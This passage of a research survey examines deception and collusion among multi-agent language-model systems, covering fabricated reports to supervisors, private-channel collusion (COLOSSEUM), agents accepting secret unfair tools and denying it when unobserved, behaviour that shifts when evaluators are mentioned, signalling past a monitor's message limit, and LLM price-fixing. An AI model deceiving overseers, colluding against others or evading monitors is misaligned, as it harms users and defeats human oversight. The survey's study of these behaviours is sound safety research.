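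One could test whether the silence is strategic by giving each competitive scout supplies that only it can gather. A scout that had kept quiet to protect its finds would then have no reason to stay quiet. The study used only GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, so it would also need repeating with other models.

Two other experiments suggest that models differ in whether they lie or withhold information. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which studied traders with private information, more intelligent agents told fewer outright lies but withheld slightly more information. Prompting agents to trade strategically had no robust effect on how they communicated, and the design could not show whether they were unable or unwilling to deceive in more complex ways.

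*Four Bridges* (2026) tested newer models in a game where one agent knows which room is deadly. The share of informed agents that deceived the others ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Opus 5 and Fable 5 usually proposed the deadly room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put someone in it. In Malenfant's warning game, Fable 5 almost always gave up points to protect a scripted partner, so its behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in the other. The informed agent ended up alone in a room with food in 91% of runs, and honest agents did so about as often as deceptive ones, so deception gained them little by this measure.

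### Games that assign deception

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. *Among Us* has a similar structure, with impostors among a ship's crew. A werewolf that admits what it is will normally lose, so a model that lies when playing one is doing what the role requires. Shi points out that such games make deception an objective of the task.

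Games such as Werewolf, which assign some players to deceive the others, can measure how well a model deceives and how well others detect it. They cannot show unintended deception by those players, because the designer asked them to deceive. False claims by ordinary villagers, who have no such assignment, would be better evidence of unintended deception, though a villager can sometimes help its side by bluffing.

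### Reports to a supervisor under pressure

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a team whose roles do not call for deception. A performer works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, such as analysing user interviews and planning a product launch. A supervisor, played by GPT-5 mini, reviews each attempt and can send it back, allowing at most three attempts per task. On average, half the tasks include an unexpected event, such as missing data or a demand from investors. Afterwards an auditor, played by GPT-5, reads the whole record and decides which attempts were deceptive.

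The table gives the average share of deceptive attempts over 20 runs per model. It also gives the supervisor's average trust in the performer, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Performer | Deceptive attempts | Supervisor's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4 | 29.7% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 31.3% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | −0.21 |
| o3 | 41.4% | 0.30 |
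| Qwen3-235B | 58.3% | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | −0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.2% | −0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.3% | −0.90 |

Most of the deception consisted of false statements. This fits the setup, because a performer must submit a report for every task and cannot stay silent as a scout can. In one case, Qwen3-235B attributed 33% of lost customers to a particular cause and cited a file that did not contain the figure.

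The auditor's definition was broad here too. It treated only the files supplied with the task as reliable, and it counted any unlabelled use of outside information as falsification, even if the information was correct. Three human annotators labelled 155 attempts, and the auditor's labels agreed substantially with theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This shows that people recognise what the auditor calls deception, but not that the performer knew its claims were false.

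Xu and colleagues tried to exclude honest mistakes by telling the auditor to check whether the performer plausibly intended to mislead for advantage. But an invented figure can look advantageous even if the performer confabulated it rather than chose it to impress the supervisor. Xu and colleagues also see a sign of intent in Gemini 2.5 Pro's claim to have "internalized" the supervisor's citation rules, which it then broke again. But a model that readily produces reassurances and tracks its sources poorly would do the same.

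Varying the pressure gives better evidence. The researchers wrote each event at four levels of pressure and tested two models. The table shows the share of attempts that were deceptive, with standard errors.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8% ± 15.2 | 58.2% ± 7.5 | 64.7% ± 10.9 | 50.6% ± 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.7% ± 5.8 | 35.6% ± 11.1 | 38.0% ± 6.7 | 47.8% ± 7.6 |

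DeepSeek's rate more than doubled from low to critical pressure, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-4o's differences are all small compared with their errors, so its apparent drop under critical pressure may not be real. Xu and colleagues suggest that the drop occurred because critical events prompted GPT-4o to remind itself to be honest.

Even DeepSeek's increase does not show that it responded to incentives, because some of the higher-pressure events also made the work harder. At low pressure, an event might remove part of a survey, while at critical pressure it might remove all the research results. Losing the data gives the performer more to gain from inventing some, but also leaves it less material for an honest report. An experimenter could separate the effects of incentives and difficulty by keeping the data the same and changing only what the performer stands to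 lose. Xu and colleagues also found that models needing more attempts had higher rates of deception, which they attribute partly to weaker ability.

The supervisor generally trusted deceptive performers less, but its agreement with the auditor partly reflects the rule about outside information that both prompts contained. The agreement was also far from perfect. The supervisor trusted o3 more than Claude Sonnet 4, although the auditor found twice as much deception in o3's work. The auditor had the advantage of seeing the whole record. In a comparison on four models, it flagged 7.1 percentage points more attempts on average than an auditor that saw only one step at a time. A verifier that reads only the latest report may miss contradictions with earlier ones.

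### Facts that get lost without a motive to hide them

Agents that all want the same result can also fail to share what they know. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know of the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four equally important strengths, but each agent knows of only one, and it is a different one for each agent. All of them therefore start out preferring A, although together they have more reasons to choose B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

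Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed two options in areas such as hiring and investment and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so the facts that everyone knew were misleading these other groups. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

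The agents could therefore weigh the evidence once they had it, but the groups lost it during discussion. The task gave the agents no reason to hide facts, and cheap-talk theory allows full honesty when agents share a goal. But the theory assumes that the sender knows what the receiver needs. Here, an agent has to realise that the one fact pointing the other way could be decisive, because others may hold similar facts.

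Anthropic compares the result to research on human groups, in which people either never mention what only they know or do not press it once a consensus has formed. The success rates do not show which of these happened, but researchers could find out by checking whether each private fact appears in the discussion. If a fact is missing, asking agents to list everything they know before stating a preference should help. If it appears and the other agents ignore it, as TeamBench's executors may have done with much of what their planners told them, a fuller list will not be enough.

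Agents that take a lone dissenter more seriously are also easier to mislead with false reports. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that any source might be unreliable. As the scout lied more, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that simply making agents more trusting would help with hidden profiles but leave them more exposed to the liar, and making them more suspicious would do the reverse.

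## What counts as collusion and how it is measured

Collusion is coordination by some agents that serves them or a side goal at the expense of the intended objective or of other parties. Suppose the web shop's executor and verifier earn points for closing bug reports quickly, and can message each other without the planner seeing. They agree that the executor will ignore the old discount codes and that the verifier will not test them. Both agents earn more points, but customers' codes stop working.

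The same two agents could use their private messages to agree on who tests which codes. This also takes coordination, but it helps the shop, so it is ordinary cooperation. If both agents run on the same model and overlook the same line in the bug report, the old codes break because of a shared error. If their prompts tell them to ignore old codes, they are following a bad instruction. An experimenter can separate these cases by closing the private channel and by deleting the instruction. Closing the channel should hinder collusion but not affect a shared error.

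Hammond (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorts failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The type of failure in this scheme depends on whether the agents stood to gain. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists collusion between algorithms in a market as one broad form, which the next section covers. This section mostly concerns collusion between agents on a team that is supposed to share a goal.

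### Collusion defined by payoffs

The definitions are easier to compare with a small example in which three agents each claim one of three repair tickets. The table shows how many points each agent earns for the team with each ticket, and the team's score is the sum. An agent that claims a ticket someone else has taken loses 3 points.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 3 | 2 |
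| **B** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The team optimum gives ticket 1 to A, ticket 2 to B and ticket 3 to C, for a total of 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. If A and B privately agree to take tickets 2 and 3, C is left with ticket 1 and the total falls to 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. A and B together gain 2 points, and C loses 5.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by comparing agents' expected payoffs with those in a baseline. Behaviour is weakly collusive if at least two agents get more than in the baseline and at least one other agent, the victim, gets less. With the team optimum as the baseline, the deal between A and B is weakly collusive.

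Strong collusion also requires both the baseline and the collusive outcome to be Nash equilibria. In the example, the team optimum is a Nash equilibrium because any agent that switched would duplicate a ticket and end up with fewer points. The collusive outcome is not, because C could also claim ticket 3 and get 5 − 3 = 2 points instead of 0. If the penalty for duplicates were 5 points or more, C would gain nothing by doing this, and the collusion would be strong.

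Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, apply only the weak definition, because language models do not necessarily play equilibria and because checking for an equilibrium would require an analysis they did not attempt. We can check every possible switch by hand in the ticket example, but in a game with many rounds we would have to rule out every alternative way an agent could respond to every possible history.

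Neither definition requires an agreement, a message or an intention. If A and B had picked tickets 2 and 3 without talking, just because they liked the titles, the payoffs would be the same, and so would the classification under both definitions.

### How Colosseum measures collusion

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for auditing collusion in teams that share an objective. It describes each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent controls some variables and picks a value for each from a finite list. The objective is a sum of functions, each of which depends on some of the variables. The ticket example is a problem of this kind. One of *COLOSSEUM*'s three tasks is a larger version of it, and the other two involve running a hospital and scheduling meetings.

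The agents talk for several rounds and then act. The researchers chose this format because the intended objective is explicit and they can calculate what would have happened if some agents had chosen differently, without rerunning the conversation. They also avoid having to trace a loss back through a long series of actions.

A coalition is Δ-collusive if its choices leave the intended objective at least Δ below its optimum:

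F(optimum) − F(observed) ≥ Δ

In the example, the loss is 10 − 7 = 3. Real teams of language models rarely reach the optimum even when no agents collude, so Nakamura and colleagues compare a run with what the same team achieves under normal conditions.

This definition does not depend on who gains. Suppose B takes ticket 3 by mistake, A keeps ticket 1 and C is left with ticket 2. The total is again 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so A and B count as a coalition that caused a loss of 3. But A gained nothing and may not have spoken to B, and under Foxabbott's definition they are not colluding.

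Colosseum also measures the coalition advantage, which is the average regret of the other agents minus the coalition's average regret. An agent's regret is the number of points it could have gained by changing only its own choice. After the deal, A and B have no regret, and C's regret is 2. The coalition advantage is therefore 2, compared with 0 at the team optimum.

This measure can miss a successful coalition. In a Nash equilibrium of the ticket game, no agent has any regret, so the coalition advantage is zero. If the penalty for duplicates is 5 points, the deal between A and B becomes strong collusion and C still loses 5 points, but the coalition advantage drops from 2 to 0. The loss still appears in the team's total, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

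### Instructed and observed collusion

Nakamura and colleagues describe a coalition's goal with a weight λ:

F_λ = (1 − λ) × team objective + λ × coalition objective

The coalition cares only about the team at λ = 0 and only about its own objective at λ = 1. Suppose A and B form a coalition whose objective is their combined points, and C takes whichever ticket is left. The intended assignment is worth 10(1 − λ) + 5λ = 10 − 5λ to the coalition, and the collusive one is worth 7 at any λ. The coalition therefore prefers to collude when λ is above 0.6.

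An auditor uses λ to describe how the agents behave; the agents do not calculate it. The specified λ describes what the prompt asks for, and the empirical λ is inferred from the agents' messages and actions. Collusion is unprompted when the specified λ is zero and the empirical λ is above zero. If the specified λ is above zero and the empirical λ is close to zero, the agents were told to collude but did not manage it.

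The researchers infer collusion from regret and from the ratings of GPT-5.4, which reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5. They do not estimate a numerical value of λ from the experiments.

### The private-channel probe

Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel to see whether they would collude unprompted. The task and prompt were otherwise the same as in a control with only a public channel, and nothing hinted that the two should collude. In a further condition, the prompt told the pair to maximise its joint reward. They tested 19 models and compared each condition with the control.

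| Compared with the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The channel alone raised the coalition advantage by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so it may have had no effect. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would move up about a third of the time. These results are weak evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that most models show a propensity to collude under this probe.

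The judge's scores rose reliably, by 0.51 points on average (0.35 to 0.71). The main text says that the private channel mostly brings out hidden collusion, which shows in actions but not in messages. The appendix, which contains the significance tests, concludes the opposite, and the numbers support that conclusion.

The researchers increased the number of random seeds from 10 to 50 for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and found that coalition advantage was 2.18 points higher (0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its effect looked large in the first round, and they describe the result as exploratory. A test on new seeds alone would be more convincing.

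A private channel also lets two agents exchange more messages, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the extra messages from that of secrecy. A control that gives the pair the same number of extra messages in public would separate the two.

### A polite division of the best tasks

The paper illustrates unprompted collusion with a private message from a classroom task. An agent tells another agent, Milhouse, that it is claiming a poster task because the task is high priority and suits its skills. It agrees that Milhouse should take a support task or another poster task, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" In the paper's example of instructed collusion, an agent proposes to keep nudging the others towards the posters so that the pair can avoid the heavy work.

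The message to Milhouse could have appeared in the public channel without anyone objecting. Nakamura and colleagues put its empirical λ at approximately zero, although their definition of unprompted collusion requires a value above zero. One of the judge's three scales assigns a score of 2 to mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation", so a small rise in that score may reflect only normal cooperation.

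A polite arrangement can still be harmful. A and B could use much the same words to divide tickets 2 and 3 between them. C would then be left with ticket 1 because it was not in the conversation, even if neither A nor B had thought about C. We cannot tell from the message alone whether this happened, so we have to check what the other agents got and whether the team's total fell.

In another experiment, Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read the private channel and report suspicious messages in public. They told it to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, even if the messages didn't mention other agents. When the pair was instructed to collude, the monitoring cut the pair's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The same rule would have flagged the message to Milhouse. A designer may accept such false alarms, since agents can make harmless agreements in public, but a flag from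 this monitor isn't evidence of a hidden goal.

### Whether collusion needs intent

There are good reasons to leave intent out of a definition of collusion. Nakamura and colleagues argue that reading conversations is unreliable without an explicit objective to compare the result with, and that a measurable loss makes auditing possible. Zeng and Rudzicz add that comparing payoffs identifies harm without assuming that the agents are rational. And the web shop's customers lose their discounts whether or not the agents intended it.

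The objection to identifying collusion by a loss alone is that a loss has too many possible causes. A weak pair of agents can lower the team's score by misreading the tickets. If the designer calls this collusion, they may choose the wrong remedy, such as closing a private channel, which may stop a deal but won't correct the misreading.

I think a measured loss should count as collusion only if there is evidence that the agents coordinated and that the coordination served them or a side goal. They need not have intended to harm anyone. The first section's test applies to the separate question of whether they were pursuing their own gain. In the ticket example, one could change the points so that A and B no longer gain by taking tickets 2 and 3. If they still divide the tickets the same way, they are probably just being helpful to whoever they are talking to.

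Researchers have also looked for collusion inside the models. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark NARCBench and found that probes trained on instructed collusion generalised only partly to uninstructed collusion.

### Plans that agents did not carry out

Agents that plan to collude do not always do it. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper" and examined a case in which two Kimi K2 agents were instructed to collude but gained little from it. One possible explanation was that others had already claimed the best tickets, so the researchers let the pair choose first, but this barely helped. The agents still did not take the better choices available, which the researchers attribute to an inability to coordinate.

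These agents most likely could not work out which tickets would maximise the pair's reward, but they may instead have gone along with the plan in conversation and then followed the team's objective, which was still in their prompt. Telling them exactly which tickets to choose for that reward would help distinguish these explanations. If they still chose other tickets, the difficulty of the calculation could not be the reason.

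With Kimi K2, a short prompt to maximise the coalition's joint reward produced a larger advantage than more forceful prompts that urged the agents to deceive and manipulate the others.

Among the 19 models, those whose messages looked more collusive did not gain a larger advantage. The correlation was −0.24 when agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude, and −0.14 when they had the instruction. Neither differs reliably from zero, though 19 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Still, a monitor that only reads messages may flag plans that have no effect and miss coalitions that communicate little.

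### Roles, persuasion and network shape

A coalition's success depends on which roles its members hold. In the hospital task, most agents run a department and one, the provisioner, distributes scarce supplies. Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to favour themselves covertly without harming the hospital's overall result. Coalitions that included the provisioner had a regret of 0.02 to 0.08, where 0 is the best possible outcome. Coalitions of departments alone had a higher regret, 0.20 to 0.32, because they had fewer ways to influence the outcome.

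The coalitions with the provisioner left the team's overall regret at its normal level, but they usually did better than the other agents. An auditor who checked only overall regret would have found nothing wrong. When such a coalition was told to damage the team even if it also harmed itself, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30.

The researchers also told coalitions in the ticket task to persuade the other agents. One tactic, helpful misdirection, presents a poor choice as good for the listener. In one run, two agents privately agreed to keep others away from a valuable ticket. One of them then publicly advised another agent, Clarissa, to take a different ticket, giving the reason that she should not overcommit herself. The other tactics were to claim authority and to present a self-serving choice as a favour to be returned.

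The averages in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment don't support their claim that persuasion generally lowered the coalition's regret. They tested three persuasion tactics on three models, each with three communication networks, which gives 27 comparisons with a coalition that used no persuasion. Regret was lower with persuasion in 13 comparisons and higher in 14. At least one tactic lowered regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and network, but this would be expected in three-quarters of combinations even if persuasion had no effect. The experiment used five random seeds per condition, which is too few to detect small effects.

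Some failures were large. Claiming authority raised the coalition's regret to 2.65 times the control in one case, and trading favours raised it to 2.77 times in another. The colluders had steered themselves towards the same ticket. Helpful misdirection was the safest tactic because it never raised regret above 1.4 times the control, but it did not help more often than claiming authority.

The shape of the network affected how much agents believed false information. In the meeting task, some agents repeated the claim that a particular colleague was away all week. In most networks, the more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it. The claim affected the team's schedule less than it affected the agents' beliefs. When each liar told a different lie, the lies convinced fewer agents but did more harm to the schedule. Belief in these lies often stayed low in networks where every agent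 was at most two steps from every other, because agents could check a claim with their neighbours.

Giving all agents a reliable record of the absent colleague's availability worked even better. It reduced the number of cases in which agents accepted the false claim from 8 of 40 to none, although the liars were about as active as before.

### Offering agents a secret advantage

Nakamura and colleagues assigned agents a private channel, while Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents in competitive four-player games would choose to have one. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and can freeze a neighbour for a few turns.

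The researchers offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or a supply of strategic hints for the pair. In the standard offer, they told the agent the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted. The table shows the percentage of offers the first agent accepted, with the channel before the slash and the hints after it.

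| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | With ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 81 / 83 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 62 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
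| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 / 0 | 58 / 90 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 49 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 / 28 | 100 / 100 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 68 | 100 / 100 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 56 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 | – |

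Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment almost always accepted a tool described as unfair. Most of them refused when the offer included ethical concerns, but the smallest Llama models and Mistral-7B did not. The four newer models refused unfair offers more often, with exceptions such as Opus 5, which always accepted the private channel but never the hints. All four accepted the private channel every time when the offer didn't mention unfairness or fighting the other players.

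The prompt's instruction to maximise survival and points explains part of the acceptance. Without it, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted every channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. Acceptance rates for the eight open-weight models did not change.

A partner's refusal could also prevent an alliance. When GPT-4.1 accepted a hint offer, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers led to an active tool.

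Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right response because the tools benefit two players at the expense of others who cannot detect them. But a player could reasonably regard such a tool as part of the rules, since these are games, one of them about bluffing, and the standard offer came from the game's designer. To test this, they removed the mention of the designer, and most models accepted about as often as before. However, no version of the offer said that the rules prohibited the tool. Acceptance would be much better evidence of a willingness to cheat if the game had a rule against private help.

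Mentioning an outside evaluator changed some decisions. Sol normally accepted 68% of unfair hint offers, but only 36% when told that an evaluator could inspect its choice. Sonnet 5 refused even neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one that could not see its decision, so being watched cannot be the only reason it refused.

The researchers also asked agents that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had accepted it. Denials were rare when the questioner could check the record. When the questioner could not, Sonnet 5 always denied it, both OpenAI models sometimes did, and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting tools open to every player, so its denials do not show that it was hiding collusion in particular.

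Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small open-weight models to see how agents use the tools. In Liar's Bar, the private channel cut the allies' rate of challenging other players from 97.6% to 30.7%. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, while the other players' average fell from 3.9 to 3.1. This matches the weak definition. About 74% of the private messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. The strategic hints also reduced challenges, but they included an instruction for the allies not to challenge each other, so the agents may just have been following it.

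In Cleanup, players outside the alliance lost far more, with their average score falling from 5.5 to 0.3 when the private channel was available. The allies' average also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9, though this change could be due to chance. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the allies still gained, because their cumulative score ended higher than that of the same players in games without tools. On the per-game averages, however, the result does not meet the weak definition, which requires every colluder to gain.

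## Price agreements between competing agents in repeated play

Sellers in a market should compete, so when they coordinate on a high price, they harm buyers rather than a team they belong to. The theory is also clearer for sellers than for planners or verifiers, because a seller's payoff is its profit and economists can calculate the equilibrium prices before any agent plays.

### One round and many rounds

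Suppose three sellers offer the same product, which costs each 10 per unit. Buyers want 100 units at any price up to 20. They buy from the cheapest seller and split evenly if prices tie. This is Bertrand competition. If all three charge 20, they share a profit of 1,000. A seller that drops to 19.99 takes every buyer and earns 999 alone. Sellers have the same incentive to undercut at any common price noticeably above 10, so in a single round the equilibrium price equals cost, or is a cent above it if sellers price in whole cents. When the products differ, some buyers stay with a more expensive seller, and the equilibrium price is between cost and the monopoly price.

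Repetition matters because sellers can respond to a price cut. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a seller gives to profit in the next round relative to profit now. It can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. Suppose n sellers agree on a price that earns them Π in total per round, and any price cut makes all of them charge cost forever after. A seller that keeps to the agreement earns Π/n in every round, which is worth

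Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ))

A seller that undercuts by a cent earns almost all of Π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if 1/(n(1 − δ)) is at least 1, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

If δ is the probability of another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The price agreement holds only if the sellers expect at least as many rounds as there are sellers, so δ must be at least 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight.

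A price agreement also requires that the sellers not know which round will be the last. If everyone knows that round 30 is the last, nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so all the sellers cut their prices then. A seller then has nothing to lose by cutting in round 29 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The condition does not depend on the agreed price. If δ is high enough to support a price of 20, it also supports 15 or 10.50, and charging cost in every round remains an equilibrium too. The folk theorem generalises this result: if players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for almost any division of payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. The sellers could take turns, share the market unequally or hold a price war every tenth round. Because so many outcomes are equilibria, a high price that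 matches one of them is weak evidence that the sellers reasoned their way there.

Some economists try to narrow the possibilities by modelling how players learn. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) finds that in a market where firms choose quantities, letting learners remember more past rounds never lowers the degree of collusion implied by their own beliefs. Experiments can test the discount condition, which predicts lower prices when there are more sellers, when the game is more likely to end soon and when the last round is known.

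### The first pricing experiment

Research on price collusion between language models began with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, January 2024). In the experiment, two GPT-4 agents sold similar but not identical products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost the seller 1. The one-round equilibrium price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with its notes to itself. It could not send messages, and nobody told it that its competitor was a machine.

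The researchers compared two prompts in 21 runs each. Both asked the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were higher still with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. Profits with the first prompt came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

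To look for punishment, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The agents evidently act on such plans, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their original plans mentioned a price war. The intervention also deleted the agent's other notes.

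The researchers also estimated how an agent's price depended on the last round's prices. With the profitability prompt, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round, compared with 0.2 cents with the other prompt. They describe this as consistent with a scheme of reward and punishment, but the punishment would be very mild. Even if the rival kept its price down permanently, the fitted response would eventually grow to only 2 cents. Under the experiment's demand formula, a patient seller facing that response would still gain by undercutting any common price above about 1.56. Agents could react more harshly to large cuts than this average suggests, but the estimated response is too weak to explain near-monopoly prices.

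In another test, agents were told to prefer earlier profit to later profit, and the average price hardly changed (1.685, compared with 1.689). This result need not count against the theory. Any discount factor δ below 1 is a preference for earlier profit, and in this market a threat to return to the equilibrium price forever would support the monopoly price at any δ above about 0.4. The instruction may not have pushed agents below that level. A stated 70% chance that the game ends after each round would have been a better test, because it would put δ below 0.4.

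The prices could also be high because the agents were still searching when the original experiment stopped at 300 rounds. Keystone, a consultancy, reports that o3-mini agents in a duopoly took 500 to 700 rounds to reach the competitive price, while GPT-4o agents sometimes had not reached it after 3,000. Keystone suggests that better reasoning makes high prices less likely. The GPT-5.2 result does not support that, but it also comes from 300-round runs.

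Other simulations have also found that prices end up above the competitive level. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, found this in a Bertrand duopoly without any instruction to collude. They also report that results differed between English and Portuguese prompts, much as cooperation differed between English and Vietnamese in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemmas.

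### Price floors and matched prices

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment had three to eight agents act as sellers, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

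Messages like these leave little doubt that the agents were coordinating. The agent's stated reason, that a price cut now reduces everyone's profit later, also matches the theory. Talking helps sellers settle on one of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows, though it does not make their agreement binding.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but perfect competition also produces identical prices, since in the Bertrand equilibrium every seller charges a price equal to cost. Whether the matching was collusion depends on the price level, which Anthropic does not report. It also does not report the models, the number of runs or the number of rounds. Without the number of rounds, readers cannot compare the result with the thresholds of 0.67 and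 0.875. A breakdown by group size would have been the most informative result, because eight sellers must be much more patient than three to sustain an agreement.

### Auctions with a chat channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studies a market where buyers are agents too. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at 80, and five buyers valued it at 100. In each of 30 rounds, buyers posted bids, sellers posted asks, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. Each agent could trade one lot per round.

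In the basic condition, GPT-4.1 sellers could message one another. In other conditions, the researchers removed the messages, added an overseer that threatened to revoke licences, or added an urgent note from the CEO. The last column below is a rough estimate of the number of lots sold, out of a maximum of 150, calculated by dividing total profit by the average margin per lot.

| Condition | Average trade price | Total seller profit | Approximate trades |
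|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and urgency | 96.16 | 450 | 28 |

Sellers who could exchange messages asked higher prices and kept them closer together, but they earned less, apparently because they lost sales. The confidence intervals for both price and profit overlap, so the experiment does not establish either difference. If the lower profit is real, the sellers' behaviour does not meet the weak definition of collusion in the previous section, which requires the colluders to gain. Agrawal and colleagues note that sellers who colluded more often earned less.

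They take 90, the midpoint between 80 and 100, as the competitive price. But with five buyers and five sellers, every price from 80 to 100 clears the market. Sellers could reach an average of 90.52 by bargaining well without any coordination, and 87.71 is no more competitive than 90.52.

A change in the sellers' payoff could also explain the urgency result. The note said that management was scoring the average price of closed trades and would decommission sellers with thin margins. This replaced the goal of total profit and gave each seller a reason to hold out for a high price on its own. The agents' coordination scores also rose, but GPT-4.1-mini assigned them based on the sellers' reasoning and could have mistaken holding out for coordination.

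After the overseer found blatant collusion, it limited all messages to five characters, but sellers kept sending signals, such as a downward arrow for lower asks.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller auction with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Agents could privately message anyone, or stay silent. The prompt told them to maximise cumulative profit and did not mention coordination. OpenAI's o3 read each game's logs and gave the game an "illegality score" out of 10. The table shows the share of games that scored 7 or more.

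| Model | Developer | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 62% |
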